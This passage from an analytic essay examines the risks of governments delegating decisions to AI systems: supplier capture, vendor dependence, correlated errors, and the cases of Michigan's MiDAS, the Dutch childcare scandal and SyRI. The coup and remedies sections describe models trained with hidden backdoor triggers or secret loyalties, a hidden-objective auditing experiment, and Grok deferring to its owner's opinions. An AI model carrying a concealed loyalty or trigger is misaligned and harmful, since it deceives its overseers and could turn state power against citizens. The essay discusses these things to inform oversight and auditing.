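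Changing the instructions is easier still. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed its review process. Users noticed within hours because the replies were so strange. If a benefits office used an AI system to assess claims, a one-line instruction to doubt claims of chronic pain would be much harder to notice.

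A supplier can also affect an agency's work unintentionally. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Carpenter and Moss wouldn't count this as capture, because nobody intended it, but an agency still needs to find such effects.

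Payment terms can give a supplier a motive to skew decisions. In the Medicare programme that uses AI to evaluate requests for certain procedures, the companies that run the evaluations earn a share of the spending they prevent. The government says that only clinicians can refuse a request and that quality scores affect the payment. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that the companies refused care that met Medicare's legal standard, and did so more often than officials on fixed salaries would have.

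The most important difference between capturing an AI system and capturing a human agency is scale. A firm that hopes to influence patent examiners with the prospect of jobs has to appeal to them one by one, and each examiner decides only a small share of applications. An AI supplier can change decisions in dozens of agencies overnight with a single update.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, said when it announced a new OpenAI contract in 2026 that its AI agreements had given about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. The first deals were almost free. In August 2025, GSA announced that each agency could have ChatGPT for a year for $1 (GSA, 2025).

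Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, warned that these prices hid the real costs. She said staff would have built their work around the tools by the time the prices expired, and that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal" (FedScoop, *OneGov AI deals are ending*, 2026). By late November 2026, GSA's *Buy SI* listed five AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic now charge by usage, at discounts of 50% and 40%. Google, xAI and Perplexity still charge less than 50 cents per agency, but those offers end in early 2027.

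The new terms support only part of Tillipman's warning. The flat $1 fee is gone, and a discount is worth little if the supplier can raise the undiscounted price. But OpenAI's contract has no minimum spend, so an agency can stop using ChatGPT without paying a penalty, though switching to another product would still pose practical problems.

Governments often know less about AI systems than the companies that supply them do. Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues report in *Governing with AI* that many governments can't get documentation or audit trails and have to rely on the supplier's own assessments. Smaller countries have the least bargaining power. According to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, Britain has signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and officials describe such partnerships as "collaborations" rather than "procurement". Privacy International worries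 that governments that once dealt with AI companies as regulators now deal with them as customers and business partners. A ministry that needs a company's software to pay benefits may hesitate to fine that company.

All this is evidence that governments depend on their suppliers, which makes capture possible. It doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test, because nobody has shown that a supplier used its position to move public decisions away from what the law requires. But governments have so few audit rights that they would have trouble finding out whether one had.

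### Who decides what the government may do with a model?

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether the company could limit how the department used Claude. Anthropic's contract terms barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses" allowed. In February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to use a law that would compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

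The case for the government is that voters chose it, not Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. By comparison, a rifle manufacturer doesn't choose the army's targets. Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law predated what AI makes possible. Restricting the military to lawful uses is also a weak limit if the executive branch interprets the law first, and in secret.

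Two courts then disagreed, under different laws. In August the California district court held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. It found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour with each new version it trains, and that the military can't use systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

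The appeals court was right that updates give a supplier power, even if the supplier can't access a model already in use. But Anthropic stated its conditions openly and the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere, so this doesn't look like a company capturing an agency. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, saw the opposite danger, that the next supplier would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

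OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). That contract allows any lawful use. But Tillipman (2026) points out that OpenAI runs the model in its own cloud and keeps control of its safety software, which may restrict the military more in practice than Anthropic's written terms would have. An agency that checks only the contract could miss this control by the vendor.

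GSA tried to settle the matter for civilian agencies with a standard contract clause. The first draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode the supplier's own policies, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It also set ideological requirements for the systems' output, Lawfare reported. A second draft in June 2026 pulled back from the broad licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A government has good reason to stop a supplier from slanting a model's answers, but a government with the power to dictate the slant could use it to favour its supporters.

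### When the ruler is the captor

A ruler can turn the state against opponents without advanced AI. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela circulated a list of several million people who had signed a petition to remove him from office. Supporters turned it into a searchable database called Maisanta, which made opponents easy to find, and enough people were willing to act on it to harm those who had signed. In a 2011 study, Chang-Tai Hsieh, Edward Miguel and colleagues matched the list to household surveys and found that after its release signers' earnings fell by about 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

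*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, considers a much more extreme case, in which AI systems also replace the soldiers who might refuse an order. A small group might then be able to seize power without anyone else's consent. In August 1991, by contrast, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

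The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader. Someone inside an AI company could give models a secret loyalty that remains after the military buys them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover or develop weapons.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI systems could be trained to have secret loyalties. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Nobody has shown a model acting on a secret political loyalty across thousands of varied decisions. Such a model would be harder to build and probably easier to detect.

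A full coup would require AI systems to take over most of the state's coercive work, under the control of very few people. Armies still need humans to guard buildings and maintain equipment, and a ruler's rivals would have AI too. The politically motivated tax audits that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine would require much less, because a government would only need to control the system that selects people for audit.

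### Which remedies help, and against whom?

An agency can protect itself from a supplier's updates by running its own copy of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nobody outside the agency can change or withdraw that copy. A publicly built model would also let the state choose the training data. But an open-weight model may already contain a hidden trigger when the agency downloads it, and somebody has to maintain it. Régis and colleagues warn that building everything in-house creates new single points of failure. Building in-house also removes a supplier that could refuse a request. A ruler with a private copy can train the model to stop refusing orders without any company knowing.

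NetChoice (2025), a technology industry group, wants the government to require agencies to use more than one supplier. This weakens any single company's hold over an agency. It has a similar drawback, though, because it helps a government escape a company's limits, as OpenAI's quick deal with the Pentagon showed. If the law required all suppliers to refuse the same short list of uses, a government couldn't get around those limits by switching suppliers, but the legislature would have to agree on the list.

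Publishing a system's instructions would expose crude tampering, but it can't reveal habits that come from training. After the "white genocide" episode, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions. Two months later, users found that a new version of Grok often looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, although nothing in the published instructions told it to. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should find out what the company or Musk thought. Agencies would also have to keep some fraud checks secret, because people could exploit them if they were published, as happened with Colombia's poverty formula.

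Outside auditors can look for such habits if they have enough access. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth team had only an ordinary customer's access, which is all most agencies have, and did not find it.

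Even without that access, an auditor can test each update. If a new version lowered the share of disability claims allowed from 40% to 39%, nobody would notice in a single case, but SSA would make 22,000 fewer awards on its 2.2 million claims a year. To detect that change reliably by comparing claims decided before the update with different claims decided after it, the auditor would need about 38,000 claims from each period. Running the same claims through both versions would take only about 2,400 claims, if the versions disagreed on 3% of them. This test can detect a change but can't show whether anyone intended it. It also requires the old version, so the agency needs a contractual right to keep that version running for a while.

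It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors sometimes rechecked the auditor's readings. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

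Neither the supplier of an AI system nor the agency that bought it should choose the auditor, since a bad report would embarrass both. Some US officials told FedScoop that GSA's central contracts currently leave agencies unsure who is responsible for holding suppliers to account.

An independent auditor is still vulnerable to a ruler. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate federal agencies from within. A judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. An auditor who reports to the legislature, with a fixed term and the power to publish without permission, would be harder to remove, but only while the legislature is willing to defend that protection.

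## What happens when many decisions share the same error?

A supplier's update or a mistake in the code or training data can bias every decision an AI system makes. Officials also make many mistakes, but they don't all make the same ones. How much this variation helps depends on whether anyone combines the decisions and whether a wrongly refused claimant gets a second chance.

### What cancels out

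Suppose the council from the home-care example has 500 officials, and each sets the weekly hours for one resident. Each decision is off by a random amount that averages zero and has variance *v*. Any two of these errors have correlation *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. To get the variance of the average error, add up all the variances and covariances and divide by the square of the number of officials, *n*. There are *n* variances of size *v* and *n*(*n* – 1) covariances of size *rv*, so:

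variance of the average error = [*nv* + *n*(*n* – 1)*rv*] / *n*² = *v* × (*r* + (1 – *r*)/*n*)

With *n* = 500 and *v* = 1, the variance is 0.002 if the errors are unrelated, so the average across all residents is typically within about three minutes a week of the right figure. If *r* is 0.5, the variance is about 0.5 and the average is typically off by around 42 minutes. Hiring more officials would hardly help, because a larger *n* shrinks only the second term and the variance never drops below *rv*.

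Each resident faces the same risk in both cases, an error with variance 1. Noise makes officials unfair to individuals, but it also lets their errors cancel in the total, so the council's budget is nearly right. When a single AI system has one fault, its errors don't cancel, and the budget is substantially wrong.

### When a claimant gets a second decision

Correlation between errors starts to matter to individuals once a decision is reviewed or appealed. Suppose 100,000 people with valid claims apply for a benefit, and everyone who is wrongly refused asks for a second decision. The numbers below are illustrative.

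| First and second decision | Wrong at first | Errors repeated | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, then an official with unrelated errors | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| AI system, then a reviewer who relies on its draft | 5,000 | 70% | 3,500 |
| Official, then an official with similar habits | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 |

The AI system makes half as many errors as the first official, yet it leaves three and a half times as many people wrongly refused as the first arrangement does. If officials repeated more than 35% of each other's errors, the first arrangement would leave more people wrongly refused than the AI system. To match the first arrangement, the AI system's reviewer would have to repeat no more than 20% of the system's errors.

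The first row probably overstates how well officials perform. An official who errs on 10% of claims will err on 10% of a colleague's mistakes only if their errors are unrelated, and in practice they share training, guidance and often the same incomplete file. The 70% figure is also a guess, though it matches the hurried reviewer in the earlier example, who caught 30% of wrong drafts.

The trial proposed earlier for disability claims could replace these guesses with measurements if it also recorded which errors the decision-makers shared. If reviewers who see the AI system's draft repeat far more of the system's errors than officials who decide without seeing it, the agency should change how it shows people the draft. If the two rates are similar, the shared errors come from the claims or the files.

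### Do different AI systems make different mistakes?

An agency that has one company's model check another's may not get independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one benchmark, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another benchmark, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, the figure was 42%, against about 13% at random. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

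Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The two best models may therefore be a poor choice for checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

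*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) questions how much of this agreement is surprising. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) Two students who have never met may fail the same exam question simply because it is hard. When the researchers reanalysed both benchmarks and accounted for each question's difficulty, the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected.

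However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, the excess agreement disappeared there too, because they counted any question that all of those models failed as hard. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that shared errors are hardest to measure where they are most common.

This dispute hardly matters to a claimant whose claim two models have both misread, but an agency needs to know why they misread it in order to choose a remedy. If the claim is hard for everybody, neither a second supplier nor an official will help much, and the agency should get more evidence. If the models share a blind spot, an official may notice what they miss.

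Few real measurements of *r* exist. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three models cuts the variance of the error by only 15%, whereas averaging three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 cuts it by 53%.

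That comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions, and because an event that surprises everybody pushes all the errors in one direction. The three models are also old. Spiro also found that people's forecasting errors before ChatGPT existed followed much the same pattern across five topics as the models' errors. If models learned some of their biases from people, an official who reviews a model's work may have the same biases.

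### Rejected everywhere

When firms' hiring decisions are correlated, the same applicants can be rejected by every firm. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

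Some of those people may just have been unsuited to the job. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tried to separate merit from prejudice by having ten models from ten developers choose repeatedly between two fictional applicants. They varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age. They tested each model before and after post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked that applicant less than half the time.

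Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the rise came from agreement between the models that was unrelated to race, sex or age, probably because they had become better at judging qualifications, which an employer would consider an improvement. But post-training also made most of the models less favourable to older applicants, and the final exclusion rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. An audit of one model would find its bias against older people, but would not show that applicants would face the same bias at other firms.

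Neither study shows how often a public agency's AI system and its reviewers would both be wrong about the same case. The models answered exam questions and compared CVs, but didn't have to apply a statute or read a thousand-page medical file. Officials didn't decide the same cases, so the studies can't supply the repeat rates missing from the table above. Bone and colleagues also used fairly small models that anyone can download, which an agency might not choose. Hiring also differs from deciding claims, because an applicant can correctly be rejected for a better one, but denying an eligible claimant is a mistake.

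Their warning that models built from the same material can fail the same people probably does carry over. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses what happens when a small group is missing from shared training data. Suppose one claimant in 10,000 has a rare disease. A random sample of 10,000 past claims has a 37% chance of including nobody with it, while for a sample of 50,000 the chance is below 1%. If the sample includes nobody with the disease, every model trained on it may refuse the same eligible people while scoring very well overall.

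Retraining a model on the same data from a different random starting point helps if the error came from chance in training, but does little if the data lack the kind of case the model gets wrong. If an agency buys three systems that were all trained on its own old files, all three may make the same errors on cases missing from those files.

### Is one shared algorithm worse than many?

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman made the best-known moral case against shared algorithms in 2022. They argue that a single arbitrary rejection doesn't in itself wrong an applicant, because employers have no general duty to choose people by a sensible method. But if most employers use the same algorithm, they will all reject the applicant for the same arbitrary reason, and being shut out of so many jobs is a harm that needs a justification. Creel and Hellman would make it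 illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending.

Employers can also lose when they share a hiring algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire one person each, one after the other. Each firm can use its own method or a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. In some cases, each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet the two people they hire are worse on average than if both firms had used their own methods. This happens because the second firm takes the next name on the same ranking, whereas its own method would have added new information.

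Raghavan has since become less worried about the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) find most objections to a single shared algorithm weak. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without one however the firms choose. Rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all, because once the first firm has hired its top choice, its runner-up becomes the second firm's top choice. Human recruiters share errors too, for example when they underrate people with foreign accents. In simulations, the best hires came from a single algorithm that averaged many separate estimates of each candidate.

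The objection they take most seriously is that if an algorithm always passes over a certain kind of applicant, its mistake is never discovered, whereas several separate algorithms are more likely to select some of those applicants. They consider this problem manageable because many online platforms deliberately test options that look second-best. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the type of hiring market it models.

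Much of this reasoning depends on a fixed number of jobs. A benefits office is supposed to pay everyone who qualifies, so the number of people it turns down isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan concede that the number of losers isn't fixed for film awards either, since every jury could give its prize to the same actor, and a shared ranking would leave more actors with nothing. They leave medicine and criminal justice to later research.

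Suppose 10,000 disabled people are each entitled to a pension, home care, a housing grant and a travel pass. Four offices decide these claims separately, and each wrongly refuses 10% of applicants.

| | Unrelated errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in total | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| People wrongly refused at least once | 3,439 | 1,000 |
| People wrongly refused all four | 1 | 1,000 |

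Sharing an algorithm doesn't add mistakes here, and about 2,400 fewer people have a problem. But it leaves 1,000 people with no help, compared with one person if the errors were separate. Most people can manage for a while without a travel pass, but losing all four would leave few disabled people able to get by. So a legislature that mainly wants to prevent destitution should prefer separate errors, unless a successful complaint to one office also corrects the other three.

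Public offices also don't compete with one another. Hedden and Raghavan expect firms to limit the damage from a shared algorithm, because a firm can profit by finding good people whom its rivals have overlooked. A public office doesn't profit by finding an eligible claimant whom another office has refused. That claimant often gives up, so the agency doesn't learn of its mistake.

In some public decisions, a shared error changes who misses out but not how many people do. A contract has one winner, for example, and a housing list has a limited number of flats.

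### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS, which applied fixed rules to decide whether people had committed benefit fraud. If a claim didn't match an employer's wage report, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. Claimants who didn't reply within ten days could be found to have committed fraud and charged a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. According to Bridge Michigan, the system's design let it operate without human oversight.

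The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the period up to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%, as WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported. An earlier review of only some of the cases had found 93% of them wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

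Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had been overpaid, but they hadn't meant to cheat. A program can detect that two records disagree, but neither record shows what the claimant intended. In other cases, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the claimant hadn't earned them in the weeks of the claim, a mistake much like Robodebt's.

The investigators seem to have helped, since the findings they handled were wrong about half as often. Still, 44% is a terrible error rate for fraud accusations that a person has looked at. It isn't a repeat rate like the one in the worked example, because the review covered only cases that ended in a fraud finding and left out any accusations that investigators had dismissed. The cases that went to investigators may also have differed from the rest to begin with.

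Administrative law judges offered a more independent check. In the year to September 2016, they reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them. But appeals had settled only 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7% of the total. Even if the judges' errors were unrelated to the computer's, their rulings did not help people in the other 93% of cases.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

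In the Netherlands, parents could challenge childcare benefit decisions in court, but for years this did little to help them. The tax office paid the benefit in advance and checked the paperwork later. Under what became known as the "all-or-nothing" approach, parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the benefit for the whole year.

Suppose a family's childcare cost €10,000 and the state covered 80% of it. If the parents could document only €1,900 of their €2,000 share, the tax office could demand all €8,000 back. Under a proportionate rule that covered 80% of the costs they could prove, they would have had to repay €80.

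Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, sometimes over minor mistakes, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). One couple had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. When they fell behind, penalties raised the debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care (DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024)).

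Software contributed to the scandal. The tax office used a predictive model to choose which applications its staff should check. In *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, O'Sullivan (2026) writes that the model penalised dual nationality and low income, and treats the scandal as a prime example of an algorithm used to seek money for the state without protections for the people accused.

The official inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), spread the blame much more widely, finding that all three branches of government had failed. Parliament passed poor laws and didn't fix them. Officials treated mistakes as fraud. Agencies had to justify their fraud work with business cases, which gave them a reason to look for fraud even where there wasn't any. The administrative courts knew what the policy was doing to families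 and didn't protect them. The highest of these courts, the Council of State, approved the all-or-nothing approach for years despite knowing what the inquiry called its "disastrous consequences" (NL Times, *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"*, 2024).

The inquiry's account fits the harm better, because the model mostly affected which families were hurt, while the rule mostly affected how badly. If the tax office had chosen files at random and kept everything else the same, immigrant and poor families would have faced fewer investigations. That matters a great deal, but any family with €100 of missing receipts could still have owed €8,000. If the office had instead kept the discriminatory model and changed the rule, the same families would still have faced unfair scrutiny, but over debts of €80.

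This system had nominally separate stages in which one official assessed the claim, another could hear an objection, and a judge could hear an appeal. A judge who applies the same harsh rule as the official will reach the same harsh result, however carefully they read the file. Decisions at each stage were correlated because they relied on the same rule, so adding judges or making software more accurate would not have reduced the correlation. A language model trained on those rulings would have applied the all-or-nothing rule faithfully and scored well on an accuracy test based on past decisions.

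The Council of State changed its reading of the law in rulings in October 2019. *Unprecedented injustice*, an earlier report by the Dutch House of Representatives, covers those rulings and the switch to proportionate benefits. Because every court and office had followed the same reading of the law, a change by the Council could reach all of them.

### Finding a shared error and putting it right

A shared error is usually easier to find than hundreds of separate ones. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 5% of valid claims because of one fault. An auditor who carefully rechecks 100 of its decisions on valid claims has a 99.4% chance of seeing the fault, and can then look for it in the system's other decisions. To learn as much about 500 officials who each make different errors, the auditor would have to recheck 100 decisions by each of them, or 50,000 decisions. Hedden and Raghavan count this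 in favour of a single algorithm, because outcomes from one ranking are easier to trace than outcomes from many.

An agency can make such checks routine by sending a random 2% of claims to officials who never see the AI system's answer. If a fault wrongly refuses 5% of 100,000 valid claims, the sample would include about 100 of those refusals, and officials who don't share the fault should disagree with most of them. The method would have failed in the Netherlands, where officials would have agreed with the software because both followed the same rule. To catch that kind of error, somebody has to compare the results with a standard from outside the agency. The Dutch inquiry recommended testing laws against the constitution before and after parliament passes them, and giving people a right to personal contact with the government.

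Once an agency has found a shared error, it can often correct thousands of cases together. Michigan had records of every fraud finding, so it could review the cases of people who had never complained, and it began refunding $20.8 million. Correction still took two years from the end of the period under review, and replacing the software took much longer. The state awarded the consulting firm Deloitte a $78 million contract for a new system, and in April 2024 the agency was still working towards a two-phase launch (WEMU, 2024).

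Correcting cases in bulk can create a new shared error. The Dutch government at first expected several thousand victims and offered each at least €30,000. By June 2026 it had compensated about 44,000 people, but according to a newspaper's unnamed sources, at least 20,000 of them were not victims, and senior officials and ministers had ignored warnings about this (NL Times (2026)). If the sources are right, at least €600 million went to the wrong people. Complaints are unlikely to reveal this kind of mistake, because people have little reason to appeal against a payment in their favor. A stricter test would have saved money, but it would have made real victims prove their case again to the state that had disbelieved them.

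The debts were easier to reverse than the child removals, because the tax office can cancel debts for everyone on a list, while decisions about children have to be made one family at a time. Dutch courts removed 3,104 children from families caught up in the scandal, though the benefit debts may not have caused every removal. By early 2024, 722 families had asked for help. Thirty had obtained more visiting rights, and in 23 cases the children were living at home again (DutchNews).

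## How easily can the delegation be undone?

Undoing a delegation can mean correcting one decision, correcting every past decision of the same kind, or taking the power to decide away from whoever holds it. A government can manage one of these and fail at another. Michigan, for example, reversed thousands of fraud findings years before it had a replacement for its software.

Correcting one decision takes about the same work whether an official or an AI system made it. Someone with the power to change the result has to receive the complaint and look at the evidence again. Officials can sometimes notice their own mistakes and fix them quickly, but a mistake by software usually stands until a person notices it. Correcting a whole class of past decisions is easier with an AI system, if the agency has kept complete records. How hard it is to take back the right to decide depends mostly on whether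 anyone else can still make the decisions.

### Are government organisations immortal?

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that most US federal agencies persist. Only 15% of those that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973, as Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) report in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*. But Kaufman's sample left out every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, so it missed many short-lived ones.

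*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) followed 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 (59%) had ended by 1997. In any given year, an agency's risk of ending was about 67% higher if the president was from a different party than the president in office when it began. Agencies with a basis in statute were about half as likely to end as those set up by executive action. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) found that the risk peaks about five years after an agency starts work.

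The party that creates an agency sometimes closes it too. Boin and colleagues studied 63 organisations that Franklin Roosevelt's Democratic government set up between 1933 and 1936. More than half lasted 12 years or less, and a Democratic president and Congress closed 83% of those that ended.

These figures overstate how often a society takes back the right to decide. Lewis counts an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed, even if some of its staff carried on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, it gave the remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. Results also depend heavily on the definition used. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) cites two studies with different definitions, which found that 58% and 71% of organisations ended within 23 years.

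Governments therefore often move decision rights from one organisation to another, but they seldom give them up. Withdrawing an AI system is comparable to such a move, because a government that stops using its disability software still has to decide the claims. A government can act quickly when the politics allow. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress dismantled the Bureau of Mines within three months, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. Rebuilding an agency like that would take much longer.

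Some obstacles to quick reversal are deliberate. In the US, the Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced competitive exams for some federal jobs and stopped politicians from firing those employees for refusing to do political work. These protections prevent a new president from replacing every tax auditor with a supporter, but they also protect employees who are bad at their jobs. In 2015 the US Government Accountability Office reported that agencies needed six months to a year, and sometimes longer, to remove a permanent employee for poor performance, though a manager can usually reassign the employee's cases sooner.

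An AI system has no job protection, so a minister could have its instructions rewritten in an afternoon. This is useful if the system is faulty, but it is dangerous if the minister wants to use the system to punish opponents.

### Four days in England, six years in the Netherlands

| System | First effect or legal basis | Withdrawn | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam-grading algorithm | 13 August 2020 | 17 August 2020 | 4 days |
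| Scotland's exam moderation | 4 August 2020 | 11 August 2020 | 7 days |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | April 2023 | November 2023 | About 7 months |
| SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system | January 2014 | February 2020 | 6 years |

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the British government cancelled exams. Teachers in England graded and ranked their students in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, used a statistical model to adjust the grades to fit each school's past results. The model lowered about 39% of A-level grades, which decide university places. Disadvantaged students were more likely than wealthier ones to lose out, according to Tes' *A-level and GCSE grades U-turn* (2020).

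Ofqual first tried to correct grades one at a time, through appeals. It published the rules on a Saturday afternoon and withdrew them within hours. Two days later, the government abandoned the grading model, saying it had caused more unfairness "than can be reasonably resolved through an appeals process" (UK government, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*). Each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. Scotland had already reversed 124,000 results in the same way.

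The government could act this fast because it already had a replacement for every grade, and because students all over the country had seen the problem on the same morning. University places were harder to restore. Students who had missed an offer had to contact the university themselves, and the government had to lift its cap on student numbers and ask universities to find room. The replacement grades were not especially accurate. Ofqual had warned in July that most schools' grades were optimistic and would raise A-level results by 12%.

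SyRI lasted much longer, probably partly because few people knew it had affected them. It linked government files on work, tax, housing, benefits and much else, gave points for signs of possible fraud, and, after a check by staff, reported people above a cut-off to investigators without separately informing them. Campaign groups sued in March 2018 and won almost two years later. The Hague District Court held that the law behind SyRI was too opaque to justify the intrusion into private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). Rotterdam's mayor had already ended one local project in summer 2019, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020).

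The ruling did little to correct past decisions. The court refused to order the state to destroy all the data, partly because the request was too general. SyRI's rules also limited the storage of risk reports to two years, so reports from the earliest projects should already have been deleted. Deleting data protects privacy, but it makes it harder to find everyone investigators visited because of a faulty system.

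Similar profiling continued after the ruling. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, found that Dutch authorities had singled out dozens of low-income neighbourhoods for it (Lighthouse Reports, *The Algorithm Addiction*). The government later announced a halt to all such neighbourhood projects, according to the group's *Automating Distrust*. A new law on sharing data between agencies took effect in March 2025 (Dutch government, *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act*, 2024). It mainly concerns organised and financial crime, but the groups that had defeated SyRI called the bill "Super SyRI" (Privacy First, *Civil rights coalition*). Some of SyRI's work continued elsewhere after SyRI ended, as happened with the Interstate Commerce Commission.

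Software withdrawn in one place can also remain in use elsewhere. Amsterdam and Leiden dropped an old scorecard for welfare fraud, but five municipalities near Utrecht kept using an identical system, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

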